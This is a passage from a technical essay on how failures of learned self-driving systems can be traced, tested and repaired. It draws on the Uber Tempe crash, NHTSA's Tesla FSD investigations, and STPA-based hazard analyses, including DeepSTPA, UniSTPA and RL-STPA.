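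The audit also flags the opposite of the Tempe failure, in which Uber's software gave too little weight to a person who mattered. The influence measurements could in principle reveal such a failure, by showing that removing a relevant object changes nothing, but the audit's rule never flags relevant objects. Low influence can be correct too, as when a car ahead is pulling away at higher speed and needs no response.

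### What a requirement for a learned message could look like

The plausibility rule is a specification of sorts, under which an object that cannot reach the car's path should not change the plan. An auditor can use it to call an interaction wrong without waiting for a crash. However, the rule relies on the model's own perception for the object's position, speed and class, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge.

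Suppose that, at the last moment when braking could have stopped the car in Tempe, perception represents the woman as a bicycle travelling along the left lane. She is outside the car's corridor and appears to be staying there, so ρ is near zero. If the planner detected her sideways movement from another part of the representation and braked, the audit could flag that as reliance on an irrelevant object. Guo and colleagues also propose deleting flagged objects automatically while the car is driving, which in this case would remove the woman from the planner's input. That would be a new interface hazard, because perception, planner and filter would each be working as designed.

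A requirement can avoid this by describing a change instead of judging an object. For example, it could require the planned speed to fall by at least a stated amount if the represented sideways speed of a person beside the lane rises from zero to 1.5 metres per second and nothing else changes. Engineers could test this on a learned representation that they can edit, even if they cannot read its format.

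That condition is hard to meet. Changing the sideways speed alone may be impossible if the network mixes it with posture and position, and a careless edit creates a combination that no real scene would produce. Editing the camera images is cleaner but slower. Someone also has to think of each requirement, as with each field in a hand-defined message. Traffic law provides requirements only for the car's outward behavior, such as waiting at a red light, and not for what perception should pass to planning.

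### How Uber repaired its rules

In Tempe, tracing led directly to lines of software that engineers could change. According to the NTSB, Uber had made several changes by the time it resumed road tests in December 2018:

- The system kept an object's previous positions when its class changed.
- It could assign a pedestrian away from a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road.
- It no longer suppressed braking in an emergency, and it braked hard even if that could only soften a collision. Uber had shortened the one-second delay in stages, testing as it went, before removing it.
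- It could build up braking four times as fast, because Uber raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³.

Each change corresponds to a rule that investigators had named, and an outsider can calculate some of the effects. If the braking cap of 7 m/s² stayed in place, the higher jerk limit lets the car reach full braking in 0.35 seconds instead of 1.4. From 20 metres per second, it then stops in about 32 metres instead of 42.

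Uber also replayed the crash in simulation with its September 2018 software. The new version classified the woman as a pedestrian 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time to avoid her. This is good evidence that the updated software as a whole would have prevented the crash, although Uber ran the simulation itself. The simulation is poor evidence about the track reset, because if the new classifier recognised her correctly from that distance and kept the label, the reset had no later change of class to act on.

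Rule changes can have side effects too. Action suppression was meant to prevent needless hard braking, and Uber reported no increase in false alarms without it. But by then the company was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, while the limit at the time of the crash had been 45 mph.

### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

On 7 October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which investigates vehicle defects and can order recalls, began a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), and the case is still open. Tesla trains end to end, and FSD drives under the constant supervision of a human driver. The opening summary, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), covers an estimated 2.88 million cars and lists 58 reports, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries and no deaths.

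Most of the reports describe cars that drove through red lights or into lanes for oncoming traffic. In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered an intersection against a red light and collided with other vehicles. At least some of the cars seem to have stopped completely before driving on. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which led NHTSA to think the problem might be repeatable.

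In December, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla, raised the total to 80 complaints and reports that might be related. For every crash, NHTSA asked for a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline had to include how the system perceived each traffic light, whether that perception was accurate, whether it conflicted with the map, what the driver's display showed and the car's planned actions. NHTSA also asked for the cause, the "failure mechanism" and the software changes Tesla had made.

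These timelines would resemble the NTSB's table for Tempe, with perception in one column and the plan in another. A jointly trained model can supply both entries without showing whether the perception output affected the plan. For example, a traffic light on the driver's display may come from an output that the planner does not use. NHTSA seems aware of this possibility, because it also asked about conflicts between what the system indicates and what it plans.

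NHTSA repeatedly gave Tesla more time to respond. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) moved the deadline for ten of the eleven requests from 19 January to 23 February. Tesla had 8,313 records left to review by hand and expected to answer the detailed questions for only about ten incidents a week. NHTSA then gave Tesla until 13 April to list Tesla's own analyses and software changes, and until 17 April to complete the crash timelines. For incidents without the agreed data, Tesla was to send a written account.

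By 2 September 2026 the case was still a preliminary evaluation, the lowest stage of a defect investigation, and NHTSA had not ordered a recall, according to Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026). The official opening summary and the letter describe what the cars did but do not give an internal cause. The only remedy they mention is at Joppa, where NHTSA understands that Tesla "has since taken action", but they do not describe the action.

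Sina reports that investigators suspected the decision-making layer because some cars had stopped for the light before driving on. Neither NHTSA document contains this inference, and a full stop is not enough to support it. A car may stop for a red light and then make a perception error, mistaking another lane's green arrow for its own signal. It may also correctly identify the light as red but set off because the car beside it did. Some drivers complained that the display showed the wrong signal, which fits a perception error in those cases. In a monolithic model, "the decision-making layer" may not refer to any identifiable part.

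The missing cause does not show that Tesla cannot trace these failures, because part of what Tesla tells the agency is secret. In a separate investigation of FSD in poor visibility, NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla requested confidentiality for an entire response, so no public version exists. Federal crash records are also heavily redacted. In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, used these records to report three further deaths and questioned how much the public can learn from them.

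The comparison with Tempe is also uneven. The NTSB studied a single crash using the developer's full data and took 20 months to publish its report, while NHTSA is looking for a pattern across about 80 reports. Some of the cars in the NHTSA case may also not have used jointly trained software, because the investigation covers every version of FSD and Tesla switched to end-to-end training partway through the product's life.

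The poor-visibility case is a more useful contrast because it involves the same company and the same agency. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) confirms that the case has advanced to an engineering analysis. There the agency does name a part of the system as its focus, FSD's "degradation detection system" (NHTSA, 2026), which is supposed to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras and alert the driver in time. Investigators can test a function with a defined task against a requirement, even if the rest of the system is a network they cannot interpret.

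It is still unclear how to fix the function, even though it has been named. Tesla updated the detection software in June 2024, but, according to Sina, NHTSA found only that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes it had identified.

### How far a developer could trace a learned failure

Muñoz judged that finding a fault in an end-to-end system is "just short of impossible". He meant both finding where in the model something went wrong and finding which part of the training data makes the model malfunction, and he raised the second problem with Yoshida too. Koopman questioned whether people can read the model at all. He told Yoshida that machine learning leaves people with "no idea what you're looking at", and that engineers need a layer in the middle that they can "wiretap". He said no company had explained in detail how it would provide one.

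Defenders of end-to-end learning can reply that large modular codebases are also hard to trace. The Tempe investigation partly supports this. Investigators traced the error to a module's output and the rule that used it, but the published account does not explain why the classifier kept changing the label. In a monolithic model, the whole path from camera to trajectory is as hard to trace as the inside of that classifier.

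This makes the modular advantage smaller than Muñoz suggests but does not remove it. In Tempe, it was enough to trace the failure as far as a module's output, because the hazard was in the rules between modules and engineers could repair those rules without knowing why the labels switched.

A developer of a jointly trained model has another advantage, which is that it can rerun the failure. Suppose Tesla has the full sensor recording from a car that stopped at a red light and then drove on. Engineers could trace the decision roughly like this:

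1. Feed the recording through the same version of the model and check that the plan again moves off. If it does not, some part of the car's internal history is missing.
2. Read how the model represents the light, from its own outputs or with a probe.
3. Edit the images so that only one thing changes, such as the green arrow for the next lane or the car alongside, and rerun the model each time.

An automated car might move off at a red light when a neighbouring car does. If the model represented the light as red, and the car stays put when engineers erase the neighbour from the recording and rerun the model, then the car moved in response to the neighbour. This test identifies a cause without anyone inspecting the network's weights. It requires the recording and the model, so outsiders depend on the developer to run it. The result can also mislead if the edits leave traces in the image that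 the network reacts to.

"Just short of impossible" is therefore too strong for a failure that a developer can reproduce. It is more accurate for Muñoz's question about data. A developer can know that the car followed its neighbour without knowing which of millions of recordings led it to do so, or in what other scenes it will do the same.

### Repair by retraining

Once engineers have traced a failure to a hand-written rule, they can rewrite the rule and list the situations it affects. For example, Uber's change to the track reset affected only objects whose class had changed. Retraining, by contrast, adjusts weights that the network uses in many situations.

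Suppose a toy model sets braking from two features of an object, sideways movement x₁ and an upright shape x₂:

b = w₁ × x₁ + w₂ × x₂

The network starts with weights w₁ = 0.2 and w₂ = 0. For a person crossing, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, so the car brakes at 0.2 when it should brake at 1. For a sapling swaying beside the road, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 1, so the car brakes at 0.1, which passengers barely notice.

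The developer adds the crossing to the training data. The slope of the squared error is 2 × (0.2 − 1) = −1.6 for each weight, so a training step of size 0.25 raises both weights by 0.4, to 0.6 and 0.4. The car now brakes for the person at 1. Nobody changed anything about saplings, but the car now brakes for the sapling at 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.7, seven times as hard as before.

Training on both scenes solves the problem, with w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1, but the developer has to know that saplings belong in the data. Such side effects are easy to see with two weights, but with 86 million the developer has to find them by running the new version through a large set of old scenes.

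Unlike a rule change, retraining on recordings of people crossing in many different ways can extend the correction to people who look and move unlike the woman in Tempe. But it also makes the old evidence less reliable. Koopman told Yoshida that a Waymo robotaxi rebuilt on end-to-end learning would be "a completely different vehicle", and that claims of safety data carrying over would be suspect. Retraining a model of the same design changes far less, but the developer still has to show which earlier results remain valid.

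The public does not know which kind of repair Tesla made at Joppa. Tesla may have corrected the map, added recordings of the intersection to the training data, or written a special rule for it. A map correction would help at other intersections only if their maps had the same error, and a special rule would help at none of them. New training data might help at many or cause new errors at some. NHTSA asked Tesla to describe each modification and to supply evidence of any reduction in violations. The answer, if made public, would show which repair Tesla made.

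## What systems-theoretic analysis can say when the model is one controller

An analyst can start an STPA without knowing how a controller works inside. The early steps need only the losses, the hazards and a diagram of who commands what. A monolithic driving model fits into that diagram as a single controller. The analyst runs into difficulty later, when explaining why this controller would give a dangerous command.

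### A small STPA of a mid-block crossing

Suppose a monolithic model is driving a car at 20 metres per second on a road like the one in Tempe. A woman pushing a bicycle is crossing the road at 1.5 metres per second, away from any crosswalk. When the car is 60 metres from her path, she is 3 metres from the edge of its lane. She will enter the lane in two seconds, and if the car keeps its speed, it will hit her a second later. The model can't steer around her because there is another car in the next lane, and a van is following close behind.

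The losses and hazards are:

- **L1:** death or injury of a pedestrian.
- **L2:** death or injury of someone in the car or in a vehicle behind it.
- **H1:** the car does not keep a safe distance from a pedestrian, which can lead to L1.
- **H2:** the car slows or stops in a way that leaves following traffic too close, which can lead to L2.

In the control loop, the model receives camera images, the car's speed and a route, and sends steering, acceleration and braking commands. A brake module turns the braking commands into force at the wheels. The cameras and speed sensors feed the resulting changes in the car's motion back to the model. Two other controllers act on the same car. A factory-fitted emergency braking system, with its own radar and camera, can also send commands to the brake module. A human supervisor watches the road, hears alerts and can take over by braking or steering.

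Leveson and Thomas call the four types of unsafe control action "provably complete", meaning that a command can go wrong in no other way. The analyst still has to think of the situations in which it goes wrong.

They also insist that the description of an unsafe control action state the true condition of the world, not the controller's belief about it. "The model does not brake while a pedestrian is walking into its path" follows this rule, but "The model does not brake because it classifies the pedestrian as a cyclist" does not, because it includes a cause. The rule suits learned models well, since a tester can know where the pedestrian is even if nobody can tell how the model represents her.

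The deadline for braking depends on the car. Suppose the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond and then slow the car at up to 7 m/s². Stopping from 20 metres per second takes 20 × 0.3 + 20² ÷ (2 × 7) = 34.6 metres, so braking has to begin about 35 metres from her path. The car reaches that point 1.25 seconds after the 60-metre mark.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Constraint to test |
|---|---|---|
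| Not given | The model does not brake while the woman is walking into its path (H1) | It must brake in every run in which she keeps walking |
| Given wrongly, too weak | It brakes too gently to stop short of her path (H1) | It must brake at 3.7 m/s² or more if it starts at 60 metres, and at about 7 m/s² if it starts at 35 |
| Given wrongly, not needed | It brakes hard when nobody is heading for its lane and the van is close behind (H2) | It must not exceed 3 m/s² when the woman is standing still on the median and the lane is clear |
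| Too late | It starts to brake less than 35 metres from her path (H1) | It must start within 1.25 seconds of the 60-metre mark |
| Stops too soon | It releases the brakes while she is still crossing its lane (H1) | It must keep braking or stand still until she has left the lane, even if something briefly hides her |
| Lasts too long | It stays stopped after she has gone and the road is clear (H2) | It must move off within five seconds |

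The limits of 3 m/s² and five seconds are only examples, and a developer would have to justify its own.

A tester can check each of these constraints in a closed-loop simulator or on a test track, using the true positions of the car and the woman and the times of the commands. Several rows catch failures that a cruder test would miss. If the model brakes at 2 m/s² from the 60-metre mark, it has reacted to her, but the car still reaches her path at nearly 14 metres per second, while she is in front of it. The last row would catch the cars that Codevilla and colleagues found stuck after stopping, which would pass any test that ended when the car came to rest.

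Testers can also use the constraints to decide what to vary. The requirement to brake does not depend on a crosswalk, a bicycle or clothing, so the tester should change all of these and expect the same result. Such a test would probably have exposed the Tempe failure even if nobody knew about the track reset. Uber had suitable equipment. According to the NTSB, it used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators to watch for jaywalkers.

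Passing such tests is limited evidence, though, because even thousands of successful runs give little information about scenes outside the speeds, lighting conditions and appearances the tester chose. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that testing alone is insufficient for assurance. Engineers of conventional systems also examine the design, which in STPA happens largely in the step that derives loss scenarios.

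### Where the loss scenarios run out

For each unsafe control action, the analyst works backwards to explain why the controller would take it. Leveson and Thomas list the possible reasons: the controller breaks down, another controller gives it an unsafe command, its control algorithm is inadequate, or its process model is wrong. In the last case, the analyst also has to ask whether bad feedback caused the error.

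The table applies these reasons to the failure to brake, first for software like Uber's and then for the monolithic model.

| Possible reason | Written stack like Uber's | Monolithic model |
|---|---|---|
| Breakdown | The driving computer loses power | The driving computer loses power |
| Unsafe command from elsewhere | The supervisor presses the accelerator | The supervisor presses the accelerator |
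| Bad feedback | Dirt covers the lidar | Dirt covers a camera |
| Inadequate control algorithm | Action suppression | The model did not respond correctly |
| Wrong process model | The track reset and the lane-following goal place the woman's future path in the left lane | The model did not respond correctly |

The last two entries for the monolithic model are identical because the analyst has no written algorithm to read and no named variables to compare with the road. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson writes that a program's process model may be contained in the variables it uses to choose its commands. A monolithic model contains numbers that serve the same purpose, but no engineer assigned them meanings, and probes can only partly make up for that.

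The scenario "The model did not respond correctly" also falls short of the handbook's own standard. In one of the handbook's examples, an aircraft's automatic brakes do not engage on landing because the controller has not registered the touchdown. Leveson and Thomas mark this draft "This scenario needs to be finished", then add reasons the touchdown signal might be missing, such as wheels sliding on a wet runway or a filter that delays the wheel-speed reading. Each reason suggests a different repair. The scenario for the learned model remains a draft, and the only repair it suggests is more training.

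*STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a newer procedure that gives loss scenarios a formal structure, meant to guide beginners who get stuck and to reveal gaps in a finished set. This does not obviously help, because the structure can show an analyst that a scenario lacks an ending, but the analyst still needs knowledge of the controller to write one.

For a learned controller, much of that knowledge lies in the training data. Nouri (2026) writes in *Accelerating DevSafeOps for Autonomous Driving via Generative-AI and Synthetic Data* that "data act as requirements for ML". On that view, an analyst looking for the flawed specification would have to search the recordings for what they lack, such as people crossing mid-block. The handbook gives no procedure for this, which is one reason for extensions such as UniSTPA that extend the analysis to the model's layers and training.

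The standard method still separates causes outside the model from causes inside it. Suppose the car fails to brake for a woman in a test. If the recorded images show her clearly and reached the model on time, and the model sent no braking command, the cause is inside the model. If the images arrived late, or the model sent a command that the brakes did not carry out, at least part of the cause is outside the model, and the analyst can usually trace that part further.

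### What Leveson and Thomas have said about machine learning

Leveson's 2026 paper, *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, mentions artificial intelligence only briefly. It describes how operators have moved from controlling machinery directly to supervising automation, which demands harder problem-solving, and predicts that AI in process control will make the resulting problems worse. This remark concerns the people who supervise a learned controller and does not explain how to analyse the controller itself.

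Thomas has gone further by applying STPA to an aircraft flown by a neural network. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) describes preparations for test flights of the XQ-58A, an uncrewed military jet. A separate programme had developed the aircraft, and the network learned to fly it by reinforcement learning in simulation. The first test flight took place in July 2023.

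Their presentation contains both kinds of loss scenario. They explain the method using the X-47B, an uncrewed aircraft that lands on carriers, and ask why its controller might abort a landing when fuel is too low for another attempt. Their scenario is complete. The controller cannot directly measure the crosswind at the landing site, so it estimates it from how far the aircraft is slipping sideways at altitude. It calculates that the crosswind is too strong, and a rule requires it to abort immediately. An engineer could add a sensor, change the rule, or give low fuel priority over crosswind.

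For the neural network on the XQ-58A there is no such scenario. Bowers and Thomas treat it as "Black-box AI" that "could do anything at any time", and ask whether the surrounding safeguards could cope. All three of their findings concern those safeguards:

- The command limiters clipped each command to a minimum and a maximum. They did not catch dangerous combinations of commands, or commands that swung back and forth with growing force.
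- A mechanism that switched the network off outside set speeds and altitudes had bounds that the team could not easily change. The team therefore could not test it without flying up to the real limits.
- The remote pilot saw whether "autonomy mode" was on, but this did not always mean that the network was in control.

The limiter problem would apply to a car too, since a cap on deceleration would not stop a model from braking and releasing several times a second. The team chose to study flight-test operations rather than the network's internal design, so the findings lie outside the network. The study shows that STPA can still produce useful findings when the network is treated as a black box, but it does not show that a deeper analysis of the network would have failed.

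Carmakers already have to treat some parts of a vehicle as black boxes. For *On STPA for Distributed Development of Safe Autonomous Driving*, Nouri, Berger and Törner (2023) interviewed 14 automotive safety experts. Twelve said that carmakers and their suppliers do not share full technical details, and the study concludes that STPA needs a modular version that works with black boxes. But a supplier can read the tracking code it withholds from the carmaker and complete the loss scenario itself. The developer of a monolithic model may be unable to do that even after inspecting every weight.

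### The joins that training leaves in place

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapts STPA to AI systems because studying a model or its training data in isolation misses hazards that arise from interactions between components. A jointly trained driving model still connects to sensors, navigation, brakes and people. For these connections, an analyst can still write loss scenarios with a specific cause.

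**Sensor calibration and timing.** Suppose the front camera has turned by one degree in its mount. At 60 metres, this shifts the woman's apparent position by 60 × tan 1°, or about one metre. The shift shrinks at 20 × tan 1° = 0.35 metres per second as the car approaches, so a person standing still appears to drift sideways at that speed. Depending on which way the camera has turned, the woman appears to be crossing at 1.15 or 1.85 metres per second instead of 1.5. Timing errors have similar effects. If the model is designed to receive an image every tenth of a second and one is lost undetected, she appears to move 0.3 metres in a tenth of a second instead of 0.15, which doubles her apparent speed.

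A network can learn to tolerate errors in camera angle and delay if its training data contains them, but training does not fix a loose camera. An analyst can set limits for both errors and require a check before each drive. Uber had recalibrated the sensors five days before the Tempe crash, and the NTSB did not find the sensors at fault.

A fault at this kind of interface occurred in October 2021. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) covers 11,728 cars that received a faulty software release. Each car had two computer chips, one of which slept while the parked car was in certain standby modes. When the car woke up, the new release could break communication between the chips. The neural networks that processed video on the chip then ran less consistently than expected and sometimes assigned negative speeds to other vehicles, which could trigger false collision warnings and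 automatic emergency braking.

Tesla does not explain how an inconsistently running network produces a negative speed. Images arriving out of order could be one cause. A car ahead travelling at 20 metres per second moves two metres forward in a tenth of a second. If the network receives the later image first, the car appears to have moved two metres backwards, as if it were driving towards the Tesla at 20 metres per second.

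Tesla repaired the fault quickly. It released the software late on a Saturday, received complaints the next morning, and by Sunday evening could reproduce the fault reliably and had found the cause. On Monday it began sending out a correction. The company had received 39 reports that were or might be related and knew of no crashes. The correction restored the link between the chips, and the filing does not mention retraining any network.

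This was a faulty link rather than a pure interface hazard, because the communication did not work as designed. It also predates Tesla's end-to-end driving model. But a jointly trained model also runs on chips, so its analysis should include the same scenario. It should also include Tesla's stopgap, which was to switch off emergency braking on some cars until the fix arrived. This removed the false braking behind H2 but left those cars less protected against H1.

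Navigation input can make a test misleading. In Tempe, the planned right turn had already slowed the Uber car from 44.7 to 40.5 mph before the software began any response to the woman crossing the road. A tester who saw only the speed might have thought the software was reacting to her. Testers should therefore run each crossing with and without a turn ahead. In another loss scenario, the navigation system sends an instruction late. If the model has learned to rely heavily on the navigation target, as Look reports of some planners, the sudden change in target may cause it to start a turn across the woman's path.

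A correct command can still have the wrong effect if it arrives late, the actuator responds slowly or the road is wet. Leveson and Thomas place such cases in a separate group of loss scenarios. In Tempe, a slight communication delay left it unclear whether the final slowdown had begun when the operator took the wheel. For the car in the worked example, each extra tenth of a second of brake delay adds two metres to the stopping distance. The engineers can measure this delay without running the driving model.

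The Volvo in Tempe had factory-installed forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber gave the NTSB two reasons for regarding them as incompatible with Uber's system. The radars used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misinterpret signals from the other. The brake module also could not prioritize between braking commands if both systems sent one.

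Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle with its own system active. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before. Even if the driver did not respond, the car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These results probably overstate the system's performance, because Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors, and the system was rated for pedestrians only up to 43 mph, slightly less than the car's speed when she would have come into range. Still, the NTSB concluded that switching the system off without fully replacing it had removed a layer of protection.

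Both reasons for switching off the factory braking system would also apply to a car with a monolithic model. If the model asks for gentle acceleration while the factory system asks for full braking, the brake module needs a rule for choosing between them. Giving priority to the stronger braking command protects the woman, but it also makes the car brake for every false alarm, with the van close behind. Ladkin's "monster task" of analysing two braking systems side by side is manageable at the level of commands, because the model, the factory system and the supervisor can each be braking or not, which gives only eight combinations. The radar interference and the order in which commands arrive make the analysis harder. After the crash, Uber made the Volvo functions available during automated driving, so the conflict was not a permanent obstacle.

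The human supervisor's unsafe control action is failing to brake when the model has also failed to. In one loss scenario, she is looking away and receives no alert. The operator in Uber's Tempe crash looked down six seconds before impact and looked up again only about one second before it. The system did not alert her when action suppression began, and its only alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

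The missing alert was a flaw, but an alert 1.2 seconds before impact would probably not have saved the woman. The operator looked up almost immediately afterwards anyway, and if a distracted driver needs 1.5 seconds to react, she could not have responded in time. Volvo's warning, 2.5 seconds before impact, would have been more useful. With the same reaction time, a brake delay of 0.3 seconds and full braking on that road, the car would have hit the woman at roughly 25 mph instead of 39.

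Replacing Uber's software with a monolithic model could make it harder to alert the operator. The start of action suppression was a defined event in the code, so engineers could have attached an alert to it. A model that fails to respond to a pedestrian may produce no such event. The alert would have to come from something else, such as the factory system or a check on where the operator is looking. Uber's in-car camera recorded this operator looking down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash, but managers reviewed operator video only infrequently.

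Handing over control creates another hazard. In Uber's car, steering was enough to disengage the automated system. In Tempe, the operator steered just before the impact but did not brake until 0.7 seconds after it. If a supervisor steers earlier but does not brake, she may cancel braking that the system has already begun. Volvo's emergency braking was active whenever a human was driving, so the outcome would depend on how quickly it took over the braking. An analyst can find this gap by asking who or what is braking the car immediately after each type of takeover.

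### Whether the analysis only restates "do not crash"

A sceptic could object that most of this is obvious. Everyone knows a car should brake for a pedestrian, and writing that requirement in a table does not make a learned model more likely to meet it.

The objection is strong for failures inside the model. The constraint "The model must brake while a pedestrian is walking into its path" is close to "do not hit pedestrians", and the loss scenario behind it adds almost nothing. Some doubt that STPA works well at this level of detail even for ordinary software. Nouri and colleagues cite earlier work which found that STPA identifies hazards well for a whole system but may not be sufficient for its subsystems and software.

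The constraints are more specific than "do not crash". A car that brakes hard for everyone standing near a road will not hit a pedestrian who steps out, but it violates the constraint that protects the van. A developer therefore has to meet both constraints with the same model, and can measure whether retraining it to meet one has made it worse at meeting the other. The constraints also give testers the 35-metre deadline and a reason to keep the test running after the car has stopped.

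The objection fails for interfaces outside the model, because engineers can use the loss scenarios there to identify what to change. They have to give the brake module a priority rule, separate the radar frequencies, and decide what happens to the brakes when a supervisor touches the wheel. They cannot settle any of these design choices from recordings of good driving, however many they have.

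## Extending hazard analysis into the model's layers and its training

When an analyst treats a monolithic model as one controller, the loss scenario ends at "The model did not respond correctly". Several research groups have tried to explain why the model failed by examining its layers, the decisions of the people who trained it, or both.

### From one controller to layers and stages

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers that combined STPA with machine learning. All but two covered only the finished system in operation, and none analysed anything smaller than a whole component. Qi and colleagues therefore proposed DeepSTPA, which adds the development stages and the layers of the network to the analysis. They tried it on an automatic emergency braking system whose network was trained with reinforcement learning.

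Some of their unsafe control actions are made by the developers, such as writing a reward that omits a secondary goal. Others occur inside the network. In one, a convolutional layer extracts too little information because its stride is too large. The layer slides a small window across the image, and the stride is the number of pixels it moves at each step. Strides multiply from layer to layer, so five layers with a stride of 2 leave one output position for every 32 pixels in each direction. If a pedestrian 60 metres away is 8 pixels wide in the image, she fills a quarter of the width of one position, and the numbers at that position also describe the road around her. An engineer can see this risk in the design before training starts.

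That is a useful warning about lost information, but it doesn't show what the remaining numbers represent or how later layers use them. Under the handbook's rules, a bad stride is also a cause, not an unsafe control action. Most of the remedies that Qi and colleagues derive, such as replaying past experience during training, are standard practice in reinforcement learning. They rate DeepSTPA as finding hazards "comprehensively" and ordinary STPA as finding them "partially" because DeepSTPA models more control actions, but they did not check whether the extra entries predicted real failures.

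*UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same two extensions to end-to-end driving. Its case is a Level 3 motorway pilot, in which the car drives itself under set conditions and a human has to take over on request. It covers only modular end-to-end models, and its diagram divides the model into three parts: perception, navigation, and prediction with planning. A monolithic model has no named modules to put in such a diagram.

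The analysis begins in the usual way, with four losses, ranging from injury to a loss of users' trust, and six hazards, including failing to keep a safe distance from other road users. The control structure has five stages, from choosing which traffic scenes to cover to operating the finished car. Kou and colleagues list 14 unsafe control actions as a representative selection.

| Stage | Unsafe control actions |
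|---|---|
| Information gathering | Scenes omit vehicles weaving at motorway ramps; scenes omit the high contrast at tunnel entrances and exits |
| Data preparation | Too little sensor data from bad weather at high speed; incomplete map entries for temporary speed limits at roadworks; conflicts between sensors left unresolved at high speed |
| Closed-loop training | Perception misses small obstacles; navigation misreads instructions at complex interchanges; prediction misjudges other cars' lane changes; optimisation favours fast cruising over safe merging |
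| Verification | The validator misses conflicts in dense traffic; the evaluator scores emergency manoeuvres too highly |
| Deployment | Safety thresholds are too lenient; emergency avoidance comes too late; the driver gets no takeover prompt when the car leaves its permitted conditions |

The list mixes decisions with results. Leaving ramp weaving out of the scenes and favouring fast cruising are decisions that someone could make differently. When a perception module misses small obstacles, that is a result of training rather than a command, and an analyst still has to explain it.

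In the entry on lane changes, misjudging another car's lane change can lead to two of the hazards, an unsafe distance and an unreasonable trajectory. These can in turn lead to injury, damage, traffic violations and lost trust. Kou and colleagues give four possible causes and a requirement for each.

| Causal scenario | Safety requirement |
|---|---|
| The training data cover too few complex lane changes | Add such scenes and create varied copies of them |
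| The model is too simple to pick up the subtle signs that precede a lane change | Add temporal attention, which lets the network compare different moments |
| Information passes between modules with a delay, so predictions are out of date | Share features between modules with little delay |
| The training objective gives too little weight to predicting lane changes | Redesign the objective |

The delay is the closest UniSTPA comes to identifying an interaction inside a network. It fits the definition of an interface hazard because perception can be accurate and planning can respond sensibly to its input while the plan still uses an old position. Suppose the car is travelling at 30 metres per second and a slower car, at 20, moves into its lane. A message that is 0.3 seconds old places the slower car three metres further ahead than it is. Engineers can measure this delay with timestamps and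 shorten it without reading the message. However, the same delay could occur in an older modular stack, and the scenario covers only when the message arrives. The track reset was a rule about what the prediction software kept and discarded, and the UniSTPA chain does not specify what a learned message keeps or discards.

The other three causes would fit almost any mistake by a learned module, and they still make sense if "lane changes" is replaced with "pedestrians away from crosswalks". To find out which one applies, a developer would have to train several versions of the model, each with one change. Kou and colleagues did their analysis without training or driving a model. They say that ordinary STPA would have missed most of the 14 entries, but they did not do one for comparison. They are probably right about how analysts usually apply STPA, but the method does not exclude developers,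 since a control structure can include people.

### Finding loss scenarios by experiment

*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) divides the network's task rather than the network itself. Developers train a policy, the learned mapping from observations to actions, on the whole mission and then test it separately in each phase.

Their example is a simulated drone, modelled on a small quadcopter, that delivers a package in a forest. It must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles and reach a point within half a metre of its target. They split the mission into flight to a point, obstacle avoidance, and descent with landing, and report results for obstacle avoidance. The four unsafe control actions for this phase follow the standard types: the drone does not avoid an obstacle, avoids one that isn't there, reacts too late, or reacts too weakly.

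To find out when these occur, Senczyszyn and colleagues placed the drone a fixed distance from a tree, with the target on the other side, and varied the wind. They ran each condition 20 times.

| Wind (m/s) | Successful runs (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 2.25 | 100 |
| 4.5 | 95 |
| 9 | 55 |
| 18 | 40 |

The drone succeeded in 90 per cent of runs with a cluster of three trees and no wind. Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute most failures to avoidance that was too strong or too weak.

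The two perfect scores are weak evidence of reliability with only 20 runs each, because a drone that fails 14 per cent of the time would still complete 20 runs in a row about 5 per cent of the time. The difference between 55 and 40 per cent is only three runs and could easily be chance. The drop from 20 successes to 11 is much too large to be chance, so the study shows that moderate wind is dangerous for this policy.

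The success rate also hid a hazard. Even with one tree and no wind, the drone came within 0.25 metres of an obstacle in runs that counted as successes, and the study lists this as a hazard. Senczyszyn and colleagues already had a better measure in the penalty they used to score this phase. It is −5 × (0.25 − d) ÷ 0.25, where d is the distance to the obstacle in metres, so a pass at 10 centimetres scores −3. Their results don't support their conclusion that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to its training, with wind up to 4.5 metres per second. The hazard occurred even in still air, and one run in 20 failed at that wind speed.

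The drone study mostly identifies the conditions under which unsafe control actions occur, which is not enough for a loss scenario. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that they can correlate conditions with failures but have only a limited understanding of the causes. They infer that training included too little wind, and added a training stage of three million steps at each wind level and a penalty for flying too close. They do not report how the retrained drone performed, so the inference remains untested. Some failures may have been unrelated to training, because a wind of 18 metres per second exceeds the drone's speed limit of 15.

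The paper also states that the method gives no formal guarantee and may miss rare cases, and that a simulation may not reproduce real failures. The method does not identify interactions inside the network, and the paper does not claim that it does.

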